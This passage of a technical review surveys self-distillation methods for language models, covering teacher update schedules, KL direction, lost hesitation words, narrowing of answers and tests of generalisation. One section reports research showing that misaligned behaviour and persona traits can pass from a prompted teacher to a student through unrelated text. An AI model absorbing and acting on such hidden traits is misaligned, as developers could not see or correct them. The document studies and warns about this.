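- The training signal doesn't fade.
- The parts of the gradient specific to one context don't push the weights off course.

A frozen teacher provides a stable target, but the signal fades as the student approaches the average teacher. Yang and colleagues conclude that the initial model limits what the student can learn. A moving teacher maintains the signal, but its target drifts. Each update lowers the loss against the old teacher and then changes the teacher, which can lower the loss further or raise it. If the change in the teacher raises the loss by more than the student's progress lowered it, the total loss rises even though the update was correct. Yang and colleagues argue that periodically refreshing the teacher only alternates between these problems, and that the context-specific parts of the gradient remain in every case.

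Ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed dataset has the same conflict between a stable target and a lasting signal as self-distillation. With any fixed objective, the average gradient is zero once the model reaches the minimum.

The ceiling is also less strict than they suggest. In SDPO, the student with a frozen teacher reached 48.8%, although the initial teacher solved only about 42% of problems when it wrote the answers itself. One likely reason is that only the teacher's weights are frozen, so the average teacher still changes as the student solves more problems and more of the teacher's prompts contain a correct program. A teacher can also give useful corrections on problems it can't solve. In another SDPO experiment, the initial teacher failed every attempt at 78% of a set of hard problems. Training on one problem at a time still found solutions to the hardest of them in 53.2% of runs, compared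 with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the untrained model.

The teacher's outputs can improve as they drift during training. The loss measures the gap between teacher and student, so it can rise because the teacher has improved faster than the student.

As discussed earlier, context-specific gradients average to zero over contexts, which weakens the claim about them. If every question has the same context, these gradients are zero and this part of the argument doesn't apply. Yang and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which a moving teacher keeps making leakage worse, but they argue for this step only in words, without a proof. The SDPO researchers and Guo and colleagues did not count references to hidden solutions, so their results don't show whether leakage depends on the teacher's schedule.

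What remains is a practical trade-off. A frozen teacher is stable but may stop helping, while a fast-moving one can reinforce the student's mistakes.

Yang and colleagues' method, RLSD, avoids the trilemma because it doesn't match distributions. As in GRPO, the reward determines whether training reinforces or discourages an answer. The ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's then changes how much each token counts. On five benchmarks with images, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 51.5% before training, 53.9% after GRPO and 56.2% after RLSD. With the published settings, though, the teacher changes a token's weight by at most 10%, and this effect fades to zero by step 50 of 200. A 2.3-point gain over GRPO is surprising for such a small adjustment, and the paper gives no uncertainty for the scores.

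They also claim that the teacher's context cannot influence the direction of the updates in RLSD. This is true of the sign of each token's contribution, but not of the whole update, which is a sum of gradients from many tokens. Weighting those tokens differently changes the direction of the sum.

### Training both branches on purpose

Sometimes the teacher needs training too, because a model may not know how to use the context. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with π-Distill. The method is meant to help a small model learn from a stronger agent whose actions are visible but whose reasoning is hidden. The teacher's context is a list of the stronger agent's actions, or a hint that the small model has written from them.

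The teacher attempts the task with this context, and both branches learn from the attempt:

Teacher's objective = reward − β · KL(teacher‖student), with the gradient through the teacher only

Student's objective = reward − β · KL(teacher‖student), with the gradient through the student only

The reward term in the student's objective raises or lowers the probability that the student, without the context, produces the teacher's attempt. Another weight balances the two objectives.

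Each KL term has a stop-gradient on the other branch, but this doesn't prevent the collapse described earlier. With equal weights, the two terms together produce the same gradient as a single KL term with no stop-gradient. In the example with A and B, they again push the student's logit up and the teacher's down, in the ratio 0.6 to 0.27. Moving the teacher toward the student is partly intended, because a teacher that stays close to the student is easier to learn from.

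The reward protects against collapse. If the context helps the model complete tasks, a teacher that ignores it will succeed less often, and the reward term will push it back towards using the context. Because the method uses GRPO, this protection is lost when all attempts at a task receive the same reward. Only the KL terms then remain, and they pull the two branches together. The method should therefore work best on tasks where the teacher sometimes succeeds, and with β small enough for the reward to matter.

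With Qwen3-8B, π-Distill did better on customer-service and travel-planning tasks than a standard pipeline that had access to the strong agent's full reasoning. In early experiments, training the teacher before the student worked less well. Feng and colleagues' student also improved more once they trained its teacher.

### Testing three choices together

Most of these studies change one design choice and hold the rest fixed, which makes their results hard to reconcile. Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, trained models with every combination of three choices:

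- text written by the student or by the teacher
- a frozen teacher, or an averaged one with α = 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 or 0.25
- forward or reverse KL.

The experiments covered these 20 combinations on five tasks and two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral 3 3B, with three learning rates and two random seeds, for a total of 1,200 training runs. The teacher always saw a full worked solution to the question.

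Three of the tasks were ordinary: calling software tools, answering chemistry questions and finding positions on a grid. The other two contradicted what the models had already learned. One rotated the compass, so that moving north meant moving east. The other used arithmetic in base 9, where 7 + 5 = 13. These rules appeared nowhere in the prompts. Qwen answered 91.4% of the mathematics questions correctly in their usual form, but only 13.5% in base 9.

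#### How fast the teacher should move

The teacher's update speed had the largest effect on learning. The table shows the median change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a frozen teacher.

| α | Qwen, tool use | Qwen, base 9 | Qwen, all tasks | Ministral, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | +2.5 | +3.9 | +4.0 | +4.9 |
| 0.05 | −2.4 | +9.0 | +6.4 | +9.0 |
| 0.10 | −18.8 | +18.4 | +6.8 | +5.8 |
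| 0.25 | −51.7 | +21.6 | +6.1 | −11.9 |

A moving teacher helped up to a certain speed but did harm at higher speeds, and the best speed depended on the task and the model. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether moving teachers are better. The learning rate probably matters too. At the highest learning rate, with forward KL, text from the teacher and α = 0.25, training did not improve Qwen's accuracy on any of the five tasks.

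The base-9 task shows how a moving teacher can help. Zuin and colleagues collected the calculations that are true in only one of the two bases. The initial teacher wrote only 18% of these in base 9, even with the worked solution in its prompt. Students trained with a frozen teacher wrote 7% in base 9, while those with a moving teacher wrote 89% at α = 0.05 and 97% at α = 0.10. As the student learns the new rule, so does its teacher, which can then teach the rule more consistently. At α = 0.25 the share reached 100%, but accuracy had collapsed.

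In a repeat of this experiment, the teacher saw only the final answer. Students then wrote at most 3% of the calculations in base 9, and a moving teacher no longer helped. In this task, the written steps clearly helped the teacher more than the answer alone did.

#### Whose text to use

Training on the teacher's text instead of the student's own helped mainly on the contradictory tasks, where it added a median of 8 points for both models. A student that always calculates in base 10 rarely writes text in which it could practise base 9. On the ordinary tasks, the advantage was 0.5 points for Qwen and 2.2 for Ministral, and on chemistry Qwen learned more from its own text. The choice of text changed scores on general benchmarks by less than one point.

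Training on teacher-written text can also fail badly in long runs. *TISD* (2026) describes a run on biology questions in which a teacher with extra context rewrote the student's responses. Between steps 245 and 320, accuracy fell from 64.8% to zero, while the average response grew from 282 tokens to the limit of 8,192. The paper suggests having the teacher choose one token, at the point where it and the student disagree most, and letting the student continue from there. In failed programs by Qwen3-8B, this led to a correct solution 9.9% of the time, compared with 1.7% for keeping the student's token and rewriting the rest.

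#### Which divergence to use

The direction of the KL had the smallest effect on learning, and its side effects differed between models. Compared with the reverse KL, the forward KL lowered Qwen's scores on general benchmarks by a median of 0.5 points but raised Ministral's by 0.2.

On the base-9 task, finding the best teacher speed under the reverse KL raised Qwen's accuracy by 42 points and lowered its general benchmark scores by 0.6 points. Switching to the forward KL with a frozen teacher added only 5.8 points and lowered the benchmark scores by 1.9. Runs with other random seeds gave similar results. For Ministral, the forward KL worked better on this task, adding 11.5 points at the best teacher speeds with no further drop in the benchmark scores. Developers therefore can't assume that the best KL direction for one model will suit another.

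Zuin and colleagues also built a mathematical model of training, with a vocabulary of eight tokens and answers four tokens long. It reproduced the main patterns. Text from the teacher helped more when the initial model was more confident in its old behaviour, and a faster teacher helped less when the context was already effective. They did not measure these quantities in the language models, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

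#### Comparison with supervised fine-tuning

The researchers also fine-tuned both models directly on the worked solutions. The table compares fine-tuning with self-distillation, using the run of each that improved most on the new task. Each cell gives that improvement and the change on general benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Task | Qwen, fine-tuning | Qwen, self-distillation | Ministral, fine-tuning | Ministral, self-distillation |
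|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +25 / −3.4 | +28 / −2.3 | +62 / −6.0 | +45 / −0.6 |
| Chemistry | +36 / −5.7 | +36 / −0.1 | +34 / −5.0 | +32 / −3.9 |
| Grid positions | +72 / −7.7 | +61 / −1.6 | +79 / −20.6 | +56 / −9.2 |
| Rotated compass | +97 / −13.1 | +88 / −1.8 | +95 / −13.5 | +76 / −2.8 |
| Base 9 | +59 / −7.9 | +51 / −2.8 | +58 / −5.5 | +40 / −4.5 |

Fine-tuning learned more in eight of the ten cases and forgot more in all ten. The two exceptions are tool use and chemistry with Qwen, two of the tasks on which Shenfeld and colleagues found that SDFT learned more than fine-tuning. Their result therefore holds for those tasks but not in general.

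Fine-tuning with a lower learning rate also reduces forgetting, so the researchers checked whether any fine-tuning run could match self-distillation on both measures. They took the best self-distillation run for each combination of text source and KL direction. In 17 of 20 cases with Qwen and 11 of 20 with Ministral, no fine-tuning run did at least as well on both measures. This comparison somewhat favours self-distillation, because each of its runs was the best of 15 settings, while fine-tuning had only seven.

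## Side effects: lost hesitation, fewer kinds of answer, copied traits

A context can change the teacher's predictions in ways that developers did not intend, and the student learns these changes too. A model with a solution in its prompt tends to write more confidently, check its work less and favour answers that resemble the solution. If the prompt gives the teacher a trait, such as a fondness for one animal, the student may learn that trait from text unrelated to animals.

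### Why "wait" becomes less likely

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, studied the ratio between the teacher's and the student's probability for a token v. When both copies have the same weights and mode, only the context c can make them differ:

u(v) = log( p(v | c, question, prefix) / p(v | question, prefix) )

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a token and the context is positive if the context makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely. When the teacher's prompt contained a solution, "Given", "Assign" and "holds" had high PMI in answers by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, while "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively" had low PMI.

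In an invented example, the student has correctly worked out that 17 × 24 = 408 and can either conclude or check the result. The table groups all other tokens as one.

| Next token | Student | Teacher, with solution | PMI | Derivative, forward KL | Derivative, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.59 | −0.40 | −0.58 |
| Wait | 0.20 | 0.02 | −2.30 | +0.18 | +0.35 |
| All others | 0.30 | 0.08 | −1.32 | +0.22 | +0.23 |

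Both directions of the KL lower the logit for "Wait". This does no harm here because the result is right. But suppose one such line in ten contains a mistake that the student can't recognise, and the teacher gives "Wait" a probability of 0.60 after those lines. The teacher's average is then 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.078, so the student learns to check its work less than half as often as it did before, even though the teacher reacted correctly to every mistake.

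Real teachers don't always react correctly. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) describes a student that wrote "But wait" during an attempt at a geometry problem and ended with a wrong answer. A larger teacher with the solution in its prompt gave "wait" less than a hundredth of the probability the student gave it, although the same teacher had favoured such words without the solution.

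Shen and colleagues tested their explanation by reversing the signal, so that training moved the student away from the informed teacher. With Qwen3-8B, GRPO alone averaged 57.4% on five mathematics benchmarks. Adding the usual self-distillation term lowered this to 30.6%, while adding the reversed term instead raised it to 65.7%. GRPO with the reversed term beat GRPO alone on all five models tested, by 2.1 to 11.5 points.

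This is good evidence that the usual term did harm in these runs. It is weaker evidence about hesitation, because the reversed term favours every token the solution made less likely, not only those that express hesitation. Reversing the sign was not enough on its own to beat GRPO. With a 4-billion-parameter model, a reversed reverse KL scored 49.5%, below GRPO's 51.3%, while a reversed Jensen-Shannon divergence, which limits the reward for any one token, scored 62.8%.

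### How much the context reveals

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) varied how much the context reveals and how many different questions the student trains on. They measured expressed uncertainty by counting occurrences of ten words: wait, hmm, perhaps, maybe, actually, alternatively, seems, might, likely and check.

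Before any distillation, the researchers looked at how a model writes with each context in its prompt. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length, answered 100 mathematics problems, each of which it normally solves between an eighth and half of the time. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Context | Accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) | Hesitation words | Per 1,000 tokens |
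|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its reasoning trace | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Answer the model had written with the full solution in view | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with its reasoning trace | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The model hesitated less with richer contexts, and not only because it wrote less.

Next they fine-tuned the same model on 800 of its own correct answers. The model wrote one set without a context, averaging about 12,000 tokens per answer, and the other with the full solution in its context, averaging about 2,000.

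| Training answers | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | AMC 2023 (%) | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Written without a context | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Written with the solution | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Every training answer was correct, so errors in them can't explain the drop. But the two sets also differ in length, and answers written with access to the solution may skip steps that the model needs when it doesn't have the solution.

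An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), comes closer to isolating the effect of expressing doubt. It instructed models to reason without expressing uncertainty, gave them no solutions, and then trained them on 800 of their correct answers. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 13.3% to 6.7% and Qwen3-8B-Base from 16.7% to 3.3%. The test has 30 problems, so these are drops of two and four problems.

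### On-policy training and a direct test

Kim and colleagues then compared GRPO with SDPO, the on-policy method described earlier, on about 14,000 mathematics problems, keeping SDPO's teacher frozen. With the DeepSeek model, GRPO raised accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0% on AIME 2024 and from 89.3% to 91.1% on AMC 2023. SDPO with the full solution lowered accuracy by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023, probably relative to the starting scores. Removing the reasoning trace from the solution made the drop smaller, but the model still scored lower than before training.

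GPT-5.4 counted expressions of uncertainty in the answers, including phrases not on the word list. The average per answer was 21.4 before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after SDPO.

The pattern was similar for Qwen3-8B with thinking enabled. With thinking disabled, GRPO made the model's answers longer and more hesitant, and its training score rose quickly. SDPO shortened the answers, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 25% to 23%.

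SDPO's learning rate was ten times GRPO's, but lowering it only delayed the decline. Slowly updating the teacher toward the student made the decline worse, as we would expect if each round of more confident answers makes the teacher more confident. Kim and colleagues also prompted the teacher to express uncertainty in its reasoning. This raised the number of hesitation words in the teacher's answers from 8.8 to 31.4, but students trained with this prompt still lost much of their accuracy.

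Kim and colleagues tested whether losing these ten words can itself cause harm by running GRPO with a penalty on them, even in correct answers. The model wrote shorter answers, and its score fell, but by less than with SDPO. Discouraging the words therefore does some harm by itself. They suggest that the rest of SDPO's drop may come from losing expressions of doubt outside their list, but other effects of the context could also explain it.

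### Why the same change can help

In chemistry, SDPO also shortens answers but improves accuracy. Kim and colleagues attribute this to task coverage, meaning how varied the questions are. The chemistry data has the same six types of question in training and testing, and SDPO's programming experiment used the same problems for both. A model has less need to consider alternatives when its tasks are familiar.

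They tested this by training Qwen3-8B, with thinking disabled, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems, and its answers were up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, its training score fell behind GRPO's.

On AIME 2024 and MATH500, whose problems differ from the training problems, models trained with GRPO scored higher the more problems they had trained on. With SDPO, accuracy fell most with the smallest training sets, and even the model trained on all 14,000 problems scored lower than before training.

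The in-domain scores in this experiment were measured on the training problems, so some of SDPO's early success may be memorisation. The model also sees each problem more often when the training set is smaller, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this repetition from the effect of less variety. It does show that training scores can rise while performance elsewhere falls.

### Thinking models and long answers

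Kaur and colleagues trained five models that reason at length before answering. The teacher saw a full solution, and the loss was a Jensen-Shannon divergence on rollouts of up to 4,096 tokens. During testing, the students could write up to 38,912 tokens. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics competitions, with 16 answers per problem.

| Model | Before (%) | After (%) | Relative change |
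|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2 | 30.8 | −17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 53.4 | −10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 57.8 | −9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 72.0 | 68.3 | −5% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 61.2 | 60.4 | −1% |

A control with a larger teacher shows that the context contributed to the losses. Qwen3-1.7B scored 37.2% before training and 39.2% after learning from Qwen3-8B without a solution in the teacher's prompt. With the solution in the teacher's prompt, the student's score fell from 37.2% to 35.0%. Both runs used the same short rollouts, so rollout length can't fully explain the losses.

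The effect also depends on the test's token limit. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, students whose teacher saw full solutions did about as well as the original models or better, because they finished sooner. At 32,000 tokens or more, this advantage shrank or reversed. The students' answers were then about 20% shorter than the original models', and they gained less from the higher limit. When the teacher saw only the final answer, both the gain at low limits and the loss at high limits were smaller. With the solution in its prompt, the teacher wrote short, accurate answers, but the student learned to write short answers more reliably than accurate ones.

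Kaur and colleagues also conclude that the method helps instruction-tuned models, which answer without long reasoning, more reliably than thinking models. Their direct comparison is weak evidence for this. After training on number puzzles, two instruction-tuned models gained 0.6 points each, while one thinking model lost 1.1 points and another gained 1.6. A test on one model, Qwen3-4B, is more convincing. Its score with thinking enabled fell from 59.1% to 53.2% after training on rollouts it wrote with thinking enabled, but only to 59.0% after training on rollouts it wrote with thinking disabled.

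To see where the context matters, they counted "forks", positions where the teacher's most likely token has a probability below 0.25. For Qwen3-4B with thinking enabled, including a full solution in the teacher's context reduced the median share of positions that were forks from about 8% to 3.5%. For an instruction-tuned model of the same size, the share stayed near 6%. A thinking model thus has more branching for the solution to suppress.

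Across the five trained models, words for checking fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens, while words for backtracking and hedging fell by less than 5%. These changes are small compared with the losses in accuracy, and Kaur and colleagues say they have not established the cause.

### Are the lost words the cause?

In the AMPLE-MATH experiments, training helped on short direct responses but did harm on long ones. Zhang and colleagues measured how each of six references changed the teacher's probability for words such as "wait", "but" and "check". All six lowered it, on average, on both kinds of response. A drop in the probability of these words is therefore not enough to predict that training will fail.

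They also removed or reduced the loss wherever the student had written such a word. If the loss at these positions were suppressing the words, the trained student should then have used them more often. Their frequency changed by between −0.3% and +1.1%, and accuracy did not improve.

This doesn't rule out Kim and colleagues' explanation. Zhang and colleagues changed the loss only in runs with short responses, where training was already helping, so they did not test whether the change would keep performance from falling in runs with long ones. They also kept the loss wherever the student could have written "wait" but wrote something else, so the teacher could still make the word less likely there.

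Kim and colleagues found that suppressing hesitation words can reduce accuracy, while Zhang and colleagues found that some students improve even when training discourages those words. The loss of accuracy probably depends on how much the student relies on noticing and correcting its mistakes, which matters more in long attempts at unfamiliar problems. Developers who only protect a list of words may not prevent the underlying change in reasoning.

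### Fewer kinds of answer

A student's answers can also become less varied while its average accuracy rises. Researchers detect this by comparing pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, with pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 is correct, both averaged over questions. Suppose one model always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance on every question. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first has a pass@16 of 50% and the second nearly 100%.

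Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, compared GRPO with SDPO on four sets of science questions. A demonstration, in their terms, is one of the student's own correct answers included in the teacher's prompt. In another version, the student learned from three teachers, each with a different demonstration.

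| Model | Training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation, one demonstration | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation, three demonstrations | 73.4 | 78.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation, one demonstration | 69.1 | 75.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation, three demonstrations | 68.7 | 75.3 |

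Qwen3-8B's pass@1 was 71.9 after training with GRPO and 73.4 after self-distillation, a difference within the variation between runs. Its pass@16 was 83.6 with GRPO and 78.5 with self-distillation, a difference clearly larger than that variation. Robert and Qader mistakenly describe the GRPO figures as the model's scores before self-distillation.

These questions are multiple-choice, and random guessing on questions with four options gives a pass@1 of 25% but a pass@16 of 99%. Some of GRPO's advantage at 16 attempts could therefore come from guesses that vary between attempts.

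A second experiment avoids this problem. Qwen3-1.7B had to find a path through a graph in which several chains of nodes, such as birds or fruits, lead from a starting point to a target. Some routes in the training graphs were short and others long. The self-distilled model had good pass@1 results on similar and larger graphs, but its answers used the fewest different chains. It failed almost completely on a harder test that blocked many of the routes, while models that had learned more varied routes could solve the test.

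#### How common answers become more common

Nicolicioiu and colleagues explain the loss of variety with the same PMI, now applied to complete answers. With a reverse KL to the teacher and a penalty of weight β for moving away from the initial model, the best student is proportional to

initial probability · exp( average PMI between answer and demonstration / (1 + β) )

In reinforcement learning with the same kind of penalty, the reward replaces the PMI. Two correct answers get the same reward, so the best model keeps the original ratio between their probabilities. In self-distillation, the ratio grows if the demonstrations favour the more common answer.

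Suppose that 75% of a student's correct answers use algebra and 25% use geometry. The teacher sees one of these answers at random and uses the same method with a probability of 0.95. With β = 0, the best student is the geometric mean of the teachers, so the ratio of algebra to geometry is

(0.95/0.05)^(0.75 − 0.25) = √19 ≈ 4.4

The student now uses algebra 81% of the time. Using its new answers as the demonstrations in the next round raises the share to 86%.

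This narrowing doesn't always happen. If the teacher copied the method with probability 0.90, the ratio would be √9 = 3, the same as at the start. With a copying probability of 0.95 and the forward KL, the best student is the ordinary average, 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.725, so algebra would become slightly less common.

More varied demonstrations did not solve the problem in the graph experiment. Nicolicioiu and colleagues gave the teacher correct paths from other models, with several levels of variety, and the students' answers varied little each time. The three-demonstration version in the table didn't help either.

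### Traits carried by unrelated text

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a model on sequences of numbers written by another model that preferred owls. The trained model came to prefer owls too. They found that this effect, which they call subliminal learning, can also transmit misaligned behaviour.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes giving the teacher its trait through fine-tuning or through a prompt such as "You are obsessed with cats". With a prompted teacher, training the student on the teacher's text without the prompt is context distillation with hard labels, on questions unrelated to the context.

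*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests how a trait passes from teacher to student. The researchers took the prompt that gives the teacher the trait and averaged the changes it made to the teacher's internal activations to get a single direction, called a steering vector. Adding this vector to the untrained model largely reproduced the trait without a prompt. Removing it from the teacher, with the prompt still in place, largely prevented the trait from passing to the student. The student seems to learn the vector because the vector slightly improves its predictions of the teacher's numbers.

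The effect is strongest when teacher and student come from the same model. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) describes the original theory, which holds that training a student on the outputs of a teacher with nearly the same starting weights also moves the student towards the teacher's trait. The theory assumes a single step of gradient descent. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits can also pass between different models if the training questions cover a broad range of topics.

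On-policy training doesn't prevent students from copying a teacher's traits. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), students trained on their own text to match the full predictions of a fine-tuned teacher. After about 5,000 samples, every student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than a matched control did, with median increases of 0.09 to 0.31.

In self-distillation, the teacher and student start from the same weights, which favours this kind of transfer. If developers distil a system prompt for one purpose, such as answering medical questions, the student may also pick up the prompt's persona or opinions, even if no training answer mentions them. Filtering the answers may not prevent this.

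A frozen teacher has the student's original weights, so any new trait must come from a difference between the two, usually the context. The experiments therefore do not imply that self-distillation creates new traits by itself. Contexts that change with every question are also less likely to pass on one consistent trait, unless they have something in common, such as a single author. However, a teacher whose weights are updated to follow the student's can reinforce a trait that the student acquired earlier in training.

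Most of the evidence concerns simple traits. Cloud and colleagues name this as a limitation and call for research on more complex traits, according to Nature Asia.

### What to log during training

The distillation loss is a poor warning sign because it measures only how closely the teacher and student agree. In one run from *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) that used a synchronised teacher, the loss and gradient were exactly zero within five steps, yet every response ran to the length limit without giving an answer. Developers therefore need to measure the student's own answers, including on questions unlike those in training.

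| What to log | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Median length and the share of responses that reach the limit | Shorter answers with falling accuracy on new tasks, or many answers at the limit |
| Hesitation words | Total per answer and rate per 1,000 tokens, on the same questions each time | A fall in the rate, especially on hard questions |
| Pass@1 and pass@k | Many samples per question, with several training seeds | Pass@1 rises while pass@k falls |
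| Entropy | Separate averages for teacher and student | A rapid change in either direction |
| Unrelated traits | Questions about preferences and opinions, compared with a student trained with a neutral context | A difference between the two students |

Developers should run the same tests on the original model and the no-context control. They should also test at the length limit people will use, because Kaur and colleagues' student models looked fine at 8,000 tokens.

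Scores on small tests can be misleading. Robert and Qader note that scores on a 30-problem competition can vary by as much as 15 points with the random seed used for sampling. Open-ended questions are better than multiple-choice ones for measuring pass@k, because guessing inflates multiple-choice scores.

Entropy can reveal a collapse early. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* describes how a context lowers the teacher's entropy, which lowers the student's. If the teacher follows the student, the teacher's entropy then falls further, and the reverse KL can speed this up. Runs can also fail with rising entropy. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, an agent's entropy rose from 0.009 to 1.27 within 12 steps, and its training reward fell to zero. Using the same method on two models, Shen and colleagues saw entropy collapse in one and rise in the other.

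A model can have stable or high entropy and still produce few kinds of answer. On the science questions, Nicolicioiu and colleagues' self-distilled models had higher entropy than the GRPO models but a lower pass@16. Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, which can be high because the same solution can be worded in several ways. To find out whether a student can still produce several solutions, developers have to compare whole answers, for example by counting the different methods in 16 attempts at the same problem.

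## Testing whether the internalised reasoning generalises

A student can match its teacher on the training questions without having learned a general method, as in the earlier example of primes below 100. To check whether it has learned one, developers have to test it on different questions. The table shows four ways to test the student in that example, whose teacher saw each number's factors.

| Test | Example |
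|---|---|
| New questions of the same kind | Is 87 prime? |
| Longer or statistically shifted problems | Is 143 prime? |
| New tasks | Reduce 39/91 to its lowest terms. |
| Consequences of what was taught | Can 91 chairs stand in 7 equal rows? |

Reducing a fraction applies the skill of factorising to a different task, while the question about chairs depends on a particular fact from the teacher's context. Test problems can also differ from the training problems without being longer, for example if the test contains many more primes than the training set did.

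A model that scores higher on a benchmark's own test split has passed only the first test. KALE's main results, OPCD's gains on medical questions and the rubric study's gains on HealthBench are all of this kind. Such gains don't predict how a model will do on the other tests, since Kim and colleagues' models quickly reached high scores on their training problems while getting worse at other mathematics.

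### Removing the reasoning one step at a time

In *Learning through Internalization* (November 2026), Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues measured what happens to accuracy on shifted problems as a model absorbs its written reasoning. Their definition of internalisation starts with a model and a slower procedure that uses it, such as running it 25 times to write out 25 steps. A copy of the model with new weights internalises the procedure if it meets two conditions:

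- It gives the same output as the procedure on every possible input.
- It takes less time than the procedure on every input.

The first condition is strict because "every input" includes inputs unlike those in training. A looser version only requires the two systems to have nearly the same average loss on a chosen distribution of inputs. Passing the first of the four tests is enough to meet this looser version. Both versions cover outputs and speed, but not how the network arrives at its answer.

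The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to simulate machines that change state with each input. Most of the machines were modular counters. A counter with n states adds each input to its current state, divides by n and keeps the remainder. For example, a three-state counter that starts at 0 behaves like this:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
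|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| New state | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

At first the model learns to read the six inputs and write all six states. The training examples then leave out the first state, so the model has to begin with 0, the state after two inputs. Later examples leave out the first two states, then the first three, until the model writes only the final state, 2, and must combine all the inputs at once.

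This training uses correct states as targets, with no KL divergence to a teacher that has extra context, so it is not context distillation. Its results are relevant to context distillation by analogy, because in both cases a model must produce without written steps what it used to produce with them. The closest experiment that does use a teacher with extra context is Snell and colleagues' work on addition, which removed the whole scratchpad at once.

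The main experiments used four-layer models and sequences of 15, 20 or 25 inputs, with 30 runs for each setting. A run counted as successful if the model got more than 95% of final states right. Models trained on only the final state failed, while models that wrote every state did well both on uniformly random inputs, like those in training, and on shifted inputs that favoured larger numbers.

Models that had absorbed the steps were often nearly perfect on random inputs, but far fewer succeeded on shifted inputs. In two runs the paper shows in detail, accuracy on shifted inputs fell as training removed more steps. A developer who tested only on random inputs would have missed the decline.

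### What a shortcut would look like

In the counter example, this could happen if the network adds up all the inputs and takes the remainder once, instead of following the states in order. The inputs above sum to 8, and 8 divided by 3 leaves 2, the right final state. This shortcut is exact if the network knows the remainder for every possible total.

But it may have learned the remainders more like a list, in which 24 gives 0, 25 gives 1 and 26 gives 2. With 25 random inputs between 0 and 2, the total averages 25 and is usually within about 8 of that. In the shifted test, the total averages 40. Only about one random sequence in 8,000 has a total of 40 or more, so the model would get little practice on that part of the list. A model that writes every state doesn't have this problem, because it only adds two numbers between 0 and 2 at a time and has practised all nine combinations.

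Tsilivis and colleagues similarly suspect that absorbing the steps forces one part of the network to apply the remainder rule to many inputs at once, which random sequences may not teach it to do reliably. They did not test this directly, but they did find evidence against the idea that the network carries out the original steps one after another in its layers. With the total number of weights held roughly constant, wider networks absorbed the steps more often than deeper ones, and even a single layer could be enough.

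Models had more trouble absorbing counters with 11 or 13 states than those with 14, 15 or 16. A network can work out a remainder after division by 15 from the remainders after division by 3 and by 5, which are smaller problems, but it can't split 13 this way. The researchers prove that a compact network can exploit such a split, and conjecture that this is why training finds those solutions more easily.

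They also tried training on all stages at once, with a marker in the prompt giving the required answer length. This model could answer immediately or write out every state, and it did better on shifted inputs when it wrote them out. The model trained by gradual removal could not fall back on writing out the states. Keeping some fully worked examples in the training data may therefore be an easy precaution.

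Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, argue on theoretical grounds that written steps help with unfamiliar problems because they can turn a new question into several familiar ones. A model that has never multiplied 7 by 26 can still work out 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. However, an early mistake changes the later questions, and depending on the task, the resulting error may stay bounded or grow linearly or exponentially with the number of steps. A model that has internalised the steps avoids passing errors from one written step to the next, but it also loses the help with unfamiliar problems.

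### A problem that needs the steps

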